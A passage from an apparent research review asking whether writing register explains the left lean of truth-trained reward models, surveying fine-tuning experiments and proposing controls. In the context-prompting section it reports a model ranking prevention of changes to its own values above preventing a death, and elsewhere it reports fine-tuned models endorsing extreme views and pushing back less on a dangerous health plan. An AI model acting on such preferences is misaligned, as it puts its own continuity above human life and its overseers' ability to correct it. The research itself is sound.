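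The effect of style should depend on what other evidence a model has. Training gives a model strong evidence against a formal sentence that names London as the capital of France, but a model comparing two invented nationalities has only the source to rely on. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule implies that register should matter most in the second case, which political opinions resemble more closely. Wan and colleagues' contentious questions also resemble that case, yet the formal edits did not help. Their models had to take an answer from the text, which favors paragraphs that address the question directly, whereas a reward model that scores a single opinion has no such question to answer.

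Scoring a text is also different from relying on it. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was by itself, and the ratings bore little relation to the win rates. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, and found that the answers agreed better with the models' behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference matched the one in the model's behaviour and was stronger, but in 38 it was significantly reversed. So a style that doesn't change a model's answers might still raise the scores the model gives. Truth-trained reward models produce only scores, so the reward models that Ghate and colleagues studied, though trained differently, are more relevant here than the question-answering experiments.

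The age of the models may also explain some of the disagreement. Wan and colleagues used models from around 2023, such as LLaMA-2, while most of the later experiments used much newer ones. But Lai's four models were all current in early 2026, and only two treated gossip differently from hard news, so age can't be the only factor. Du and colleagues found that smaller models and base models accepted falsehoods from the text more readily than larger and instruction-tuned ones. The Pythia models that showed the left lean are small base models with a scoring layer, so results from large commercial assistants may not predict their behavior well.

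Finally, a rewrite that alters the claim can either create or hide an effect of style. If a verbose answer adds evidence, length itself looks valuable, and if a rewritten news story loses names, a respectable register could look useless. Du and colleagues had the best control over the claim and found that formal wording helped, but they used plain facts rather than opinions. Political statements of about 13 words should be easier to rewrite faithfully than a news article, because they contain few details to lose. For example, "Paid family leave should be mandated by law to support working parents" could become "The law should make employers offer paid family leave, to help out working parents". But the casual version mentions employers and the original does not, and someone would have to notice that before scoring the pair.

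## Experiments that tune or prompt a model in a different register

A style swap changes the text a model reads. Researchers can also change the register a model writes in, by fine-tuning it on answers in a different register or giving it a task that calls for one. They can then check whether its opinions change too. If the persona hypothesis is right, a model that learns to write like a certain kind of source might also adopt that source's views.

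The training experiments of this kind use ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to produce example answers. Training lowers the loss

L = −Σ log P(word | question, preceding words)

where the sum runs over the words of each answer. The formula contains no second answer, so nothing cancels. If every example is in academic prose, the model learns to write academic prose. A reward model trained on pairs in which both texts are academic has little reason to reward that register. Register therefore has more opportunity to affect opinions here than in truth training with well-matched pairs.

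### Economics answers in two tones

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, varied political slant and tone separately. They had Claude Opus 4 write a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical economics questions. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer focuses on how taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning one focuses on fairness and the wealth of those at the top. The prompt required equally credible academic prose in all three and banned partisan vocabulary and any mention of parties or politicians. Another Claude model then rewrote each answer in the plain, conversational tone of a chatbot, with instructions to keep every claim and the slant. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the six sets of answers.

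They then asked the models about ten subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. GPT-4.1 also acted as judge, scoring each response from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Two other measures needed no judge. In one, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to 159 questions. In the other, they answered 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys, and the researchers subtracted their closeness to Republicans from their closeness to Democrats. The table shows how far each model moved from the original GPT-4.1, with negative numbers for a move to the right:

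| Measure | Tone of training answers | Right slant | Balanced | Left slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | Academic | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Judge's score | Assistant | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Share of left-leaning choices | Academic | −0.27 | −0.10 | +0.16 |
| Share of left-leaning choices | Assistant | −0.37 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Survey answers | Academic | −0.039 | −0.013 | +0.025 |
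| Survey answers | Assistant | −0.049 | −0.001 | +0.026 |

On every measure, the shift followed the slant of the economics answers. The left-leaning and right-leaning answers shared a tone, so the shift must have come mostly from their content. Register also isn't needed to explain why the shift spread to other subjects. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "general political neurons", internal units that influence a model's stance on all the topics tested. Training on one topic could therefore change the model's stance on others through these units.

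The effect of tone is less clear. The assistant tone weakened the shift in both directions on the judge's scores, and scores from three other judge models showed the same pattern. But on the two measures without a judge, the right-slanted set moved the model further in the assistant tone. The same happened on the Political Compass, a questionnaire whose economic scale runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right). GPT-4.1 started at −8.38 and moved to −4.00 after training on the right-slanted academic answers, but to +1.38 after training on the assistant versions. The measures may differ because a model that has learned to write like a chatbot also mentions both sides, as chatbots often do, which would pull its written answers towards the middle but not its multiple-choice answers. Graham and colleagues did not test this.

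If GPT-4.1 associated academic prose with left-leaning writers, as the style explanation requires, it should have ended up further left after training on the academic sets than on the assistant sets with the same slant. With the balanced answers, which have no slant to interfere, it ended up further right on all three measures after training on the academic version than on the assistant version. With the slanted answers, the direction of the difference varied. This is evidence against a general link between academic prose and left-leaning opinions, at least in GPT-4.1. But academic economics may have different political associations from other scholarly writing.

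Even the balanced sets moved the model right of its starting point. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual views. The model may instead have learned to weigh both sides. Its original answers on the ten subjects averaged about 0.58 on the judge's scale, where 0.5 is neutral, so a shift of −0.05 brought it closer to the middle. On everyday questions about topics such as food and leisure, where it started near 0.5, the slanted sets moved it but the balanced academic set hardly did. This fits the second explanation better. Training a right-leaning model on the balanced sets would test this directly, since learning balance should move it left.

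The team also tried changing the register through prompting alone, by telling GPT-4.1 to act as an economist who emphasises market efficiency. The model readily adopted a dry academic tone, but its opinions on other subjects shifted less, and less coherently, than when the prompt contained five example answers instead. The team doesn't publish the judge's scores for this test, but mentions that the change of tone sometimes produced high ones. If the judge reacts to tone, that would be a problem for every result that depends on it.

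### Scores for extreme views

Some of the economics models also gave extreme responses. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 to draw out extreme left-wing ones, and had GPT-4.1 score the responses from 0 (no extreme content) to 1:

| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right slant, academic | 0.28 | 0.31 |
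| Right slant, assistant | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced, academic | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Balanced, assistant | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Left slant, academic | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Left slant, assistant | 0.08 | 0.29 |

On the right-wing prompts, the balanced academic set raised the score as much as the right-slanted one, so a slant isn't necessary for the increase. Academic training also gave a higher score than assistant training in five of the six pairs of scores. Register may have changed the model's views, but the scoring rules could also explain some of the increase. The score was 1 minus a judge's rating of how strongly the response resisted the extreme view. A response got full marks for resistance only if it objected and explained why the idea was harmful, while a neutral or evasive one got about half marks. A model that had learned to explain ideas drily, without addressing the user, could therefore score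 as more extreme without endorsing anything. Some of the published responses do endorse extreme views, so the scoring rules can't account for the whole increase.

### Accurate food advice in a wellness voice

The food-safety experiment comes closer to isolating register. Graham and colleagues had Claude answer 100 technical questions about food safety as a risk scientist would, and again with accurate information in the voice of "a polished wellness publication". A third version contained pseudoscience. A GPT-4.1 judge then scored the fine-tuned models' responses on a different scale, from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous):

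| Questions about | Score before training | Change after scientific version | Change after wellness version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety, not used in training | 0.06 | −0.02 | +0.47 |
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 |
| Science in general | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 |
| Architecture and design | 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.53 |
| Hobbies, games and practical skills (control) | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 |

The researchers told the judge to score style, not correctness, so the scores do not establish that accurate answers in the wrong voice made the model credulous about health, architecture and much else. Such an effect would mean that register had changed what the model was willing to believe, which is close to what the pretraining account needs. But one signal the researchers listed was whether the language was clinical and precise or warm and "wellness-coded". A model that had learned to sound like a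 wellness magazine would therefore get a higher score even if its beliefs had not changed.

The model had learned from accurate answers about food safety and presumably still gave mostly accurate ones, yet its score on that subject rose by 0.47, almost as much as the 0.48 rise on health. The rise on health could therefore come from the model using the same style on a neighbouring subject, without any new false beliefs.

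The control questions suggest the same thing. One is whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, which leaves little room for credulity, and the rubric assigns such questions 0.5. Yet the wellness version raised the control score from 0.34 to about 0.61, and the scientific version lowered it to about 0.07. The judge was evidently responding to tone. Subtracting the control's rise from the rise on health leaves 0.21, but even that could come from tone, because a wellness voice can use more of its typical vocabulary on health than on jigsaws. On general science questions, the rise was slightly smaller than on the control.

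A second measure depends less directly on style. The team wrote 40 prompts in which a user describes a delusion or a dangerous plan, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly each model pushed back, from 0 to 1:

| Model | Pushback |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.74 |
| Scientific version | 0.82 |
| Wellness version | 0.58 |
| Pseudoscience version | 0.10 |

The fall from 0.74 to 0.58 is more worrying than the change in style, because a user may act on the response. But tone affects this score too. In the rubric, scores of 0.7 to 0.9 mean clear pushback, and scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean gentle correction that acknowledges the user's feelings. On average, the wellness model still corrected the user, but less firmly. Some responses may have contained no correction, and Graham and colleagues print one that offers sympathy where the original model had corrected the user.

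Among the other fine-tuned models, pushback was lower for four of five sets of economics and music answers after the answers were rewritten in the assistant tone, and unchanged for the fifth. The average fell from 0.79 to 0.74. None of these sets concerned health, so a friendlier tone may itself reduce pushback, or at least the judge's rating of it. The lowest score outside the pseudoscience version, 0.51, came from a model trained on right-leaning answers to practical business questions. A score of 0.58 is therefore not specific to the wellness voice, and it would take several training runs per set to tell how much these scores vary by chance.

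The rewriting also changed more than register, because the instructions called for framing food as clean or contaminated, and pure or compromised, which judges food as well as describing it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) shows how much such framing can matter. Changing the politically associated terms in a question, without changing what it asked, moved the stated positions of open-weight models by an average of 0.88 points towards the side associated with the new terms. Building a political assumption into the question moved them by 1.22 points.

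In the one published example of the food answers, the scientific version names an equation for growth rates and gives thresholds for acidity and moisture. The wellness version omits these and describes the speaker's own kitchen habits. A model could learn from this that personal experience is a good reason to believe something. That would change its standards of evidence, and the change would come from the content of the answers.

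The false version is further evidence that content matters, since it raised the credulity score on health by 0.88 and nearly eliminated pushback. OpenAI found that fine-tuning on incorrect answers in a narrow domain caused harmful behaviour in other domains, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Results from the wellness model suggest that correct answers can still change a model's manner, and perhaps its caution, without producing the broad harmful behaviour OpenAI measured.

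The result most relevant to the left lean comes from a smaller replication with Gemma, an open model from Google. Graham and colleagues scored the Gemma versions of the food models on the political scale. Training on the accurate scientific answers moved Gemma right by 0.03, and the wellness version made no clear difference. So learning to write true statements in the register of a reliable source doesn't automatically make a model lean left. The experiment doesn't replicate the study by Fulay and colleagues, because it had no false answers for contrast and didn't involve a reward model.

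### Cultural associations in music, sport and bird names

A text can also suggest a political identity through its subject matter, without stating a political opinion or adopting a particular register. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short, conversational answers to 100 questions about music. One set of answers expressed a preference for country, and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop. Averaged over the same ten subjects as before, the country set moved the model right by about 0.22 and the other set moved it left by 0.15. The country set had at least as strong an effect as 200 right-leaning economics answers, although it mentioned no policies or politicians. It also raised the score on the extreme right-wing prompts to 0.65. Both sets used much the same register, so the cue was probably the cultural association between musical taste and politics.

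Another set of music answers was written in the voice of a snobbish professor who prefers classical music. It moved the model right on personal relationships (−0.19) but left on non-Western politics (+0.10). When the team rewrote the answers in the assistant tone, the shifts were −0.17 and +0.11. Across all ten subjects, the shifts before and after rewriting correlate at about 0.93, so removing the professor's tone hardly affected which way the model moved on each subject. This suggests that the attitudes in the answers mattered more than the tone.

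Cultural associations don't always have the effect one would expect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 100 examples each, all asking for the model's favourite sports team. Terry trained one copy to name teams from coastal American states, which are often associated with liberals, and the other to name teams from the South, which is more often associated with conservatives. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative, then asked both to rate their agreement with nine political items from 0 to 9.

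Both models changed, but in much the same way, and neither moved left or right overall. They supported gun rights, usually a conservative position, more than the original model did, and they also supported abortion more. Both often gave 0 for support of the American immigration enforcement agency, where the original model gave 5.

The two models differed little, and style can't explain the difference because both training sets consisted of the same question followed by a team's name. Both sets taught the original model, which usually said that it had no personal opinions, to state a preference without qualification, and this may explain the change. Terry also thinks training may have made the models less coherent, since many of their explanations were irrelevant or contradicted the number they had just given.

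This matters for truth training because it shows that political answers can change even when the training data have no political direction. A researcher who had trained only the coastal model might have attributed its support for abortion to coastal culture, but comparison with the southern model rules that out. A run with shuffled labels would similarly show whether truth itself causes the left lean. The amount of incidental change probably depends on the data. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compared ordinary control datasets with target datasets chosen for their possible political effect. In one comparison using Gemma, the control data only marginally changed the score for social attitudes, while the target data clearly changed it.

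Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found that training models to express harmless but unpopular tastes led to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Further tests indicated that the unpopularity was the cause. As with country music, the tastes seem to have acted as a cue to the kind of speaker who would hold them.

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues comes closer to testing wording alone. As Terry summarises it, they trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it then behaved more generally as if it came from that century. An old name and a modern one can refer to the same bird, so the choice between them is in principle a matter of style, though the old names also have a cultural association with their period. The result shows that a model can infer a great deal about a speaker from vocabulary alone, which supports the idea that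 partisan terms such as "estate tax" and "death tax" could suggest a whole set of opinions. It gives less support to the idea that long noun phrases or an impersonal tone could do so, because people of all political views use them.

### Neutral prompts and the register of the task

Prompts can change a model's register without any training, and even a prompt that seems neutral elicits a particular register. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same choices in five contexts. In four, the model had to reason as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The fifth was the bare question that earlier studies had treated as neutral.

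Asking the question without specifying a context produced formal, essay-like reasoning, with more hedging than in any other condition. School essays were the most formal and vlogs the least. The Reddit posts and vlogs had five to ten times as many contractions as the answers given without a specified context. A researcher who asks a chatbot for its opinions this way is therefore measuring the opinions it gives in formal prose.

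The models' preferences changed with the context too. In one set of questions, the models chose between two of 15 countries, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and question, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons. For one of the models, rewording the prompts within the same context made a significant difference in only 10% of comparisons, while changing the context did so in 37%.

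On subjective questions about countries, the models' answers appear to vary with register. All five models favoured the richer countries of the Global North more than usual in the formal neutral context, and the Global South more than usual in the informal vlogs. But a vlog also differs from a bare question in its audience and first-person point of view, so this contrast can't isolate the effect of formality.

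A second set of choices makes it possible to check whether register was responsible. The models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing their own shutdown, and Trhlik and colleagues ranked the outcomes separately in each context. If formality determined the rankings, two formal contexts should agree better than a formal and an informal one:

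| Contexts compared | Formality | Average change in rank | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and school | Both formal | 2.0 | 15% |
| Neutral and news | Both formal | 2.2 | 22% |
| Neutral and school | Both formal | 2.6 | 30% |
| Reddit and vlog | Both informal | 2.9 | 24% |
| School and vlog | Formal and informal | 1.9 | 12% |
| News and vlog | Formal and informal | 2.0 | 15% |
| Neutral and vlog | Formal and informal | 2.5 | 22% |
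| School and Reddit | Formal and informal | 2.8 | 23% |
| News and Reddit | Formal and informal | 2.9 | 24% |
| Neutral and Reddit | Formal and informal | 3.5 | 34% |

School essays and vlogs differed most in formality, but their rankings of outcomes agreed most closely. On average, an outcome's rank changed by 2.4 places between contexts of similar formality and by 2.6 between contexts of different formality. Without the Reddit comparisons, those averages are 2.3 and 2.1, so the small difference in the expected direction disappears. The team measured formality only on the country questions, but the contexts probably affected tone similarly in both tasks.

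In school essays, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to its own values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlogs and for none in the other three contexts, even though two of those, news articles and bare questions, are also formal.

The changes also persisted, but were smaller, when the models gave only their choice without reasoning. For Qwen, the number of units of one outcome it would trade for another typically varied by a factor of 2.33 between contexts when it reasoned first and 1.36 when it did not. Writing in a particular register therefore isn't necessary for the effect, though it may strengthen it. Naming the task was enough to change the choices, perhaps because the models associated Reddit posts or school essays with certain views and readers.

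Overall, these values changed more with other factors that varied alongside register than with register itself. The study didn't measure left-right politics, so it can't show whether a formal prompt makes a model's politics more left-leaning. Testing this would require asking for the same task, for the same audience, in both formal and casual prose, and comparing the political opinions in the answers.

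## Rival explanations and the test that would separate them

Changing a model's register can change its answers, but that doesn't show that register causes the left lean in truth-trained models. At least four other explanations fit the main result, and none of them involves wording.

### True and false claims in political statements

Some political statements assert or assume facts, and a model trained on truth may score them higher when the facts are right. One left-leaning statement in TwinViews describes police reform as necessary to address systemic racism and excessive use of force. It assumes that both problems exist, and researchers can investigate whether they do. The right-leaning statement paired with it recommends more support and power for law enforcement, and assumes much less.

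If left-leaning statements more often rest on claims that experts accept, Hagendorff's argument about scientific consensus would explain the lean without appealing to style. Direct evidence is scarce. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that most research on political bias uses opinion-like questions and doesn't test how models reason about verifiable claims. *From Delegates to Trustees* provides the best indirect evidence, since it found that finished models sided with expert consensus.

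This explanation would fail if the lean were just as strong on statements that make no checkable claims. The topic regression already counts against it somewhat, since the gap is larger on labour unions than on climate change. Researchers could test it better by having people mark the checkable claims in every TwinViews pair, then comparing the lean in pairs with and without them.

### Positions that experts hold

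A base model could also learn that certain opinions usually come from experts. Truth training might then raise the score of those opinions however they are worded.

Models do respond to signs of expertise. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had language models choose between two answers labelled with different sources. The models tended to favour an answer labelled as an expert's over one labelled as an ordinary person's, and either over one from an unknown source. They never mentioned the labels when explaining their choices. But these labels identified experts explicitly, while a political statement would have to suggest them through its position alone.

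*Reward Model Perspectives* provides some evidence against the idea. It compared seven preference-trained reward models, two of them built on Pythia, with 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. The models' scores best matched the opinions of Southerners and of people with less formal education, which would be surprising if reward models favoured professors' opinions. However, the comparison used the spread of scores across all the answer options, so a model with hardly any preferences would match whichever group was most divided.

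A base model can distinguish Republican from Democratic text. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a single direction in a language model's internal values that separates the two. About 94% of the time, a randomly chosen tweet from one party lies further along this direction than a randomly chosen tweet from the other. Strengthening or removing the component along this direction while the model generated text shifted its output. But Republican and Democratic tweets differ in topic and vocabulary as well as position, so the direction could represent any of these.

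One could test the explanation by measuring how much more probability the base model assigns to each political statement after "A professor argues that" than after "A man in a bar argues that". If this difference didn't predict later scores among statements in the same register, that would count against the explanation.

### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models might also lean left because their base models already favor left-leaning values, whoever holds them. The best evidence that such preferences survive further training is *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, in which Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma.

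Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with models built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked words for agency (individual achievement), such as "success", higher and words for communion (relationships), such as "love", lower. The word probabilities of the underlying base models differed in the same way.

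The researchers also trained reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Two models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly, although their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

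Each truth-training run on the generated facts used only about 1,600 pairs, so any values already in Pythia would probably have survived. Inheritance of values from the base model also fits the effect of model size. When Christian and colleagues compared word probabilities across the Llama and Gemma families, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with the size of either model.

But agency and communion are not the same as right and left. The study also measured differences between model families, so it doesn't show which way Pythia leans. Ceron and colleagues provide a clue. In their pooled pretraining and fine-tuning data, left-leaning documents dealt more with renewable energy and LGBTQ minorities, and right-leaning ones more with taxation and law enforcement. These subjects match the truth-trained models' lean on each topic more closely than the counts of positions did. The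 match is imperfect because right-leaning documents also concentrated on gun laws, where the models lean slightly left, and The Pile's subjects differed somewhat from those of the other collections.

If inherited values cause the lean, the same truth training should produce different leans in base models with different values. The explanation would fail if a base model that clearly preferred right-leaning statements leaned left after training as strongly as one that had preferred left-leaning statements.

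### Fine-tuning of any kind

Perhaps any fine-tuning would have shifted the political scores, and truth has nothing to do with the lean. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, researchers fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, four with strong political content and four without, and gave them the test before and after. Across 32 comparisons each on the social and economic scales, the political data changed the score significantly in 24 and the neutral data in 26.

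These figures include changes in either direction, so they don't explain why 11 of 12 truth-trained cases moved the same way. A shared starting point might explain it, because every reward model begins with a scoring layer of random weights, which can favour one side by accident. Fulay and colleagues changed the data split and the order of examples between runs, but don't state whether they also changed the initial layer. If all the runs of one base model shared a layer that happened to favour the left, they could all lean left. This would happen by chance in all three base models one time in eight, which makes 11 cases out of 12 much less impressive.

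Training was also brief. The team went through each dataset once in batches of 128. If a batch held 128 pairs, a run on the generated facts updated the weights only about a dozen times, so some influence of the initial layer may well have survived.

Training a model on the same pairs with shuffled labels would settle whether learning truth causes the left lean. With random labels, each pair is as likely to push the weights one way as the other, so the pushes mostly cancel. If all 1,600 pairs pushed equally hard, correct labels would produce 1,600 pushes in one direction, while random labels would typically leave a net √1600 = 40 in an unpredictable direction. The model trained on shuffled labels should therefore move about 2.5% as far as the one trained on correct labels. If it leaned left just as strongly, learning truth could not be the cause.

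It would also be useful to do a run with every label reversed, so that the model learns to reward falsehood. The lean should then turn right if truth training caused it, but stay left if the initial layer did. Both controls would take little compute, since the original runs were so short.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "style swap" means rewriting the political statements so that both sides use the same register. "SciQ-type pairs" are true and false training examples that hardly differ in style.

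| Explanation | Style swap | Shuffled labels | SciQ-type pairs | Topics with little factual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false claims | Lean stays | Lean disappears | Lean stays | Little or no lean |
| Positions that experts hold | Lean stays | Lean disappears | Lean stays | Lean stays if experts tend to take one side |
| Inherited values | Lean stays | No consistent lean, unless any training brings the values out | Lean stays, but varies with the base model | Lean stays, and may be strongest here |
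| Any fine-tuning | No clear prediction | Lean stays | Lean stays | No clear prediction |
| Style: training-pair account | Lean shrinks or disappears | Lean disappears | Little or no lean | Lean stays if the sides differ in register |
| Style: pretraining account | Lean shrinks or disappears | Lean disappears | Lean stays | Lean stays if the sides differ in register |

Inherited values are the hardest explanation to test. A randomly initialized scoring layer starts with no connection to the base model's values, so training has to create one. True statements might do so if the model represents them as similar to statements that fit those values. In that case, shuffling the labels would break the connection even though the values came from pretraining.

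No column clearly separates inherited values from positions that experts hold, so a test would need to vary the base model. A researcher could pretrain two small models on the same political opinions, attributing the left-leaning ones to experts for one model and to casual writers for the other. If truth training produced the same lean in both, the link with expertise would not be the cause.

The SciQ results are evidence against the training-pair account but don't rule it out. The style swap is the most informative missing experiment because it could separate the pretraining account from the content-based explanations.

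### The decisive experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run this experiment on a truth-trained model. The closest studies each lack an essential part of it. Ghate and colleagues crossed values with styles, but their models had learned from preferences or general training. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) had a language model rewrite nine neutral statements in eight styles, such as angry, populist and informational, and scored the rewrites with models that predict social media engagement. The neutral statements had no stance to compare, and nobody checked the facts by hand. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a model reworded partisan news under rules that protected the facts and viewpoint, but human readers judged the results.

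A full experiment would start with several hundred political points, some factual and some purely about values. For each point, a writer would compose a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement that take opposite sides on the same point, unlike most TwinViews pairs. The writer would then produce three versions of each statement, worded as a policy brief, a news report and casual talk. The researcher would put the same question, or none, before every statement.

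People who don't know the purpose of the study should then check the statements. Each checker would see one version at a time and write down what it claims, which side it takes and how formal it sounds. The researcher would keep a set only if the claims match across registers. Graham and colleagues used a similar procedure for their left-leaning and right-leaning answer options, with language models as checkers. Six models from different providers recovered the political labels with 92% agreement. Two models rated how extreme each option was without seeing its partner. The left-leaning options averaged 45.8 out of 100 and the right-leaning ones 43.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

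The next step is to score the statements before and after truth training. Since a base model can't produce scores, the "before" scores have to come from a comparable model. The best choice is probably a copy of the model that starts with the same random layer but trains on shuffled labels. Another option is to start with an existing preference-trained reward model, which can already produce scores, and train it further on truth.

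Suppose the truth-trained model gives these average scores, using only two registers for simplicity:

| | Formal | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Right-leaning | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A left-leaning stance is worth 0.10 in either register, and formal wording is worth 0.20 on either side. Now suppose that in the political text of interest, 80% of left-leaning statements and 40% of right-leaning ones are formal. The averages are then

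left: 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56

right: 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.38

The raw gap is 0.18. Stance accounts for 0.10 of it, and register for the other 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.08.

Comparing the model with its twin shows how much of the register's share comes from truth training. If the twin gave formal wording a bonus of 0.15, truth training added only 0.05, which adds 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 to the gap. The researcher would first have to put both models' scores on a common scale.

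### When register helps one side more

The raw gap divides less cleanly if formal wording helps left-leaning statements more than right-leaning ones. Suppose formal right-leaning statements score 0.40 instead of 0.50, and the other scores stay the same. Formal wording then adds 0.20 to the score of a left-leaning statement but only 0.10 to that of a right-leaning one. The right-leaning average falls to 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.34, and the raw gap grows to 0.22.

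How much of that gap comes from register depends on which side the researcher adjusts. If left-leaning statements were formal only 40% of the time, their average would fall from 0.56 to 0.48, so register would account for 0.08. If right-leaning statements were formal 80% of the time, their average would rise from 0.34 to 0.38, so register would account for 0.04. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because register affects the average for left-leaning statements more than the average for right-leaning ones. The researcher should therefore publish all the cell averages instead of a single percentage "due to style".

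Such an interaction would suggest that the scores depend on how well the wording fits the likely speaker, as in Guan's experiment.

### Rewriting tools

Language models could do most of the rewriting. Yang and Carpuat had a model describe the style of an example text in terms of Biber's registers, then rewrite another text to match. In one test, informal sentences about entertainment became formal 89% of the time. On a measure of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, the model's rewrites scored 0.55, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.88 for the dataset's reference rewrites. The model had only 3 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably do better, but the gap between 0.55 and 0.88 is large enough that people need to check whether the rewrites keep the original claims.

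Some unintended changes can be cancelled out. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, rewrite each text twice, once into the target style and then back again, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original:

effect of formal wording = score(formal rewrite) − score(plain rewrite)

One demonstration measured how much a reward model's score for a film review depended on whether the review began with a vowel, which should make no difference. A review full of typing errors scored −7.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening, it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the opening, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gave an effect of zero.

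This method works only if the unintended changes are the same in both directions of rewriting. That is doubtful for register, since a model may add hedges when making a text formal and vivid details when making it casual. The method also assumes that such changes add the same amount to the score whatever the register or stance. Still, rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60, and TwinViews has a similar number of statements, most of them much shorter.

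The habits of whoever writes the statements can also affect the scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a reward model's sensitivity to the style of particular language models is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and with 4–16% for individual models. Several models and some people should therefore write the statements, so that one writer's habits aren't mistaken for an effect of register.

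It would take less work to leave the statements unchanged and correlate their scores with their register features. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) did something similar while training a model to argue about moral dilemmas. Half of the replicated register features were significantly related to the reward, and words of necessity such as "must" had the strongest positive relation. This kind of analysis can identify promising features, but texts that use "must" may also make different claims from texts that don't, so the correlation could come from content rather than register.

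### Suppressing style inside the reward model

Researchers can also change the model instead of the text. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity correlated with five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then fixed those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values so that their activity no longer varied with the text.

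The benefits were mixed. On a test where the better answer has the plainer presentation, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model but fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for another. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy on the same test by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and suppressed the features that responded to style. *BiasReducer* (2026) trained such features to correspond to seven named attributes of an answer.

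None of these tools is ready to use on political statements. Most of what they suppress is formatting, which a single sentence doesn't have. A researcher would have to find the relevant neurons again, using pairs of statements that differ in register but not in stance. The main danger is that a neuron might respond to both. If the base model associates formal prose with the left, suppressing "formality" could also remove part of the model's representation of left-leaning opinions. The lean would then shrink even if wording had not caused it. Before interpreting the result, the researcher should check that suppression hasn't made the model less accurate at telling left from right.

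### When wording is part of the claim

A more basic objection is that changing some wording also changes the claim. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, distinguish a phrase's denotation (what it refers to) from its connotation (what else it suggests). The two phrases in their title refer to the same people. Yet "undocumented workers are undocumented workers" is trivial, while "undocumented workers are illegal aliens" is a political remark. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences have the same meaning. They do if meaning is only what a phrase refers to, but not if it includes the inferences the phrase invites.

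Language software tends to mix a word's denotation, or what it refers to, with its partisan associations. Webson and colleagues trained a network to separate them in word representations based on congressional speeches. In the original representations, 76% of the words most similar to a strongly partisan word belonged to the same party. In the denotation part, this fell to 59%, while the share on the same policy topic rose from 35% to 53%. The separation was partial, so a researcher could not rely on it to remove every partisan association.

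The experiment can avoid much of the problem by varying partisan vocabulary separately from register. A statement about the "estate tax" should keep that term in both the policy brief and casual talk, and a separate comparison could replace it with "death tax". *Can AI Debias the News?* provides a model, since one of its studies allowed only charged words to be replaced and the other also allowed changes to sentence structure.

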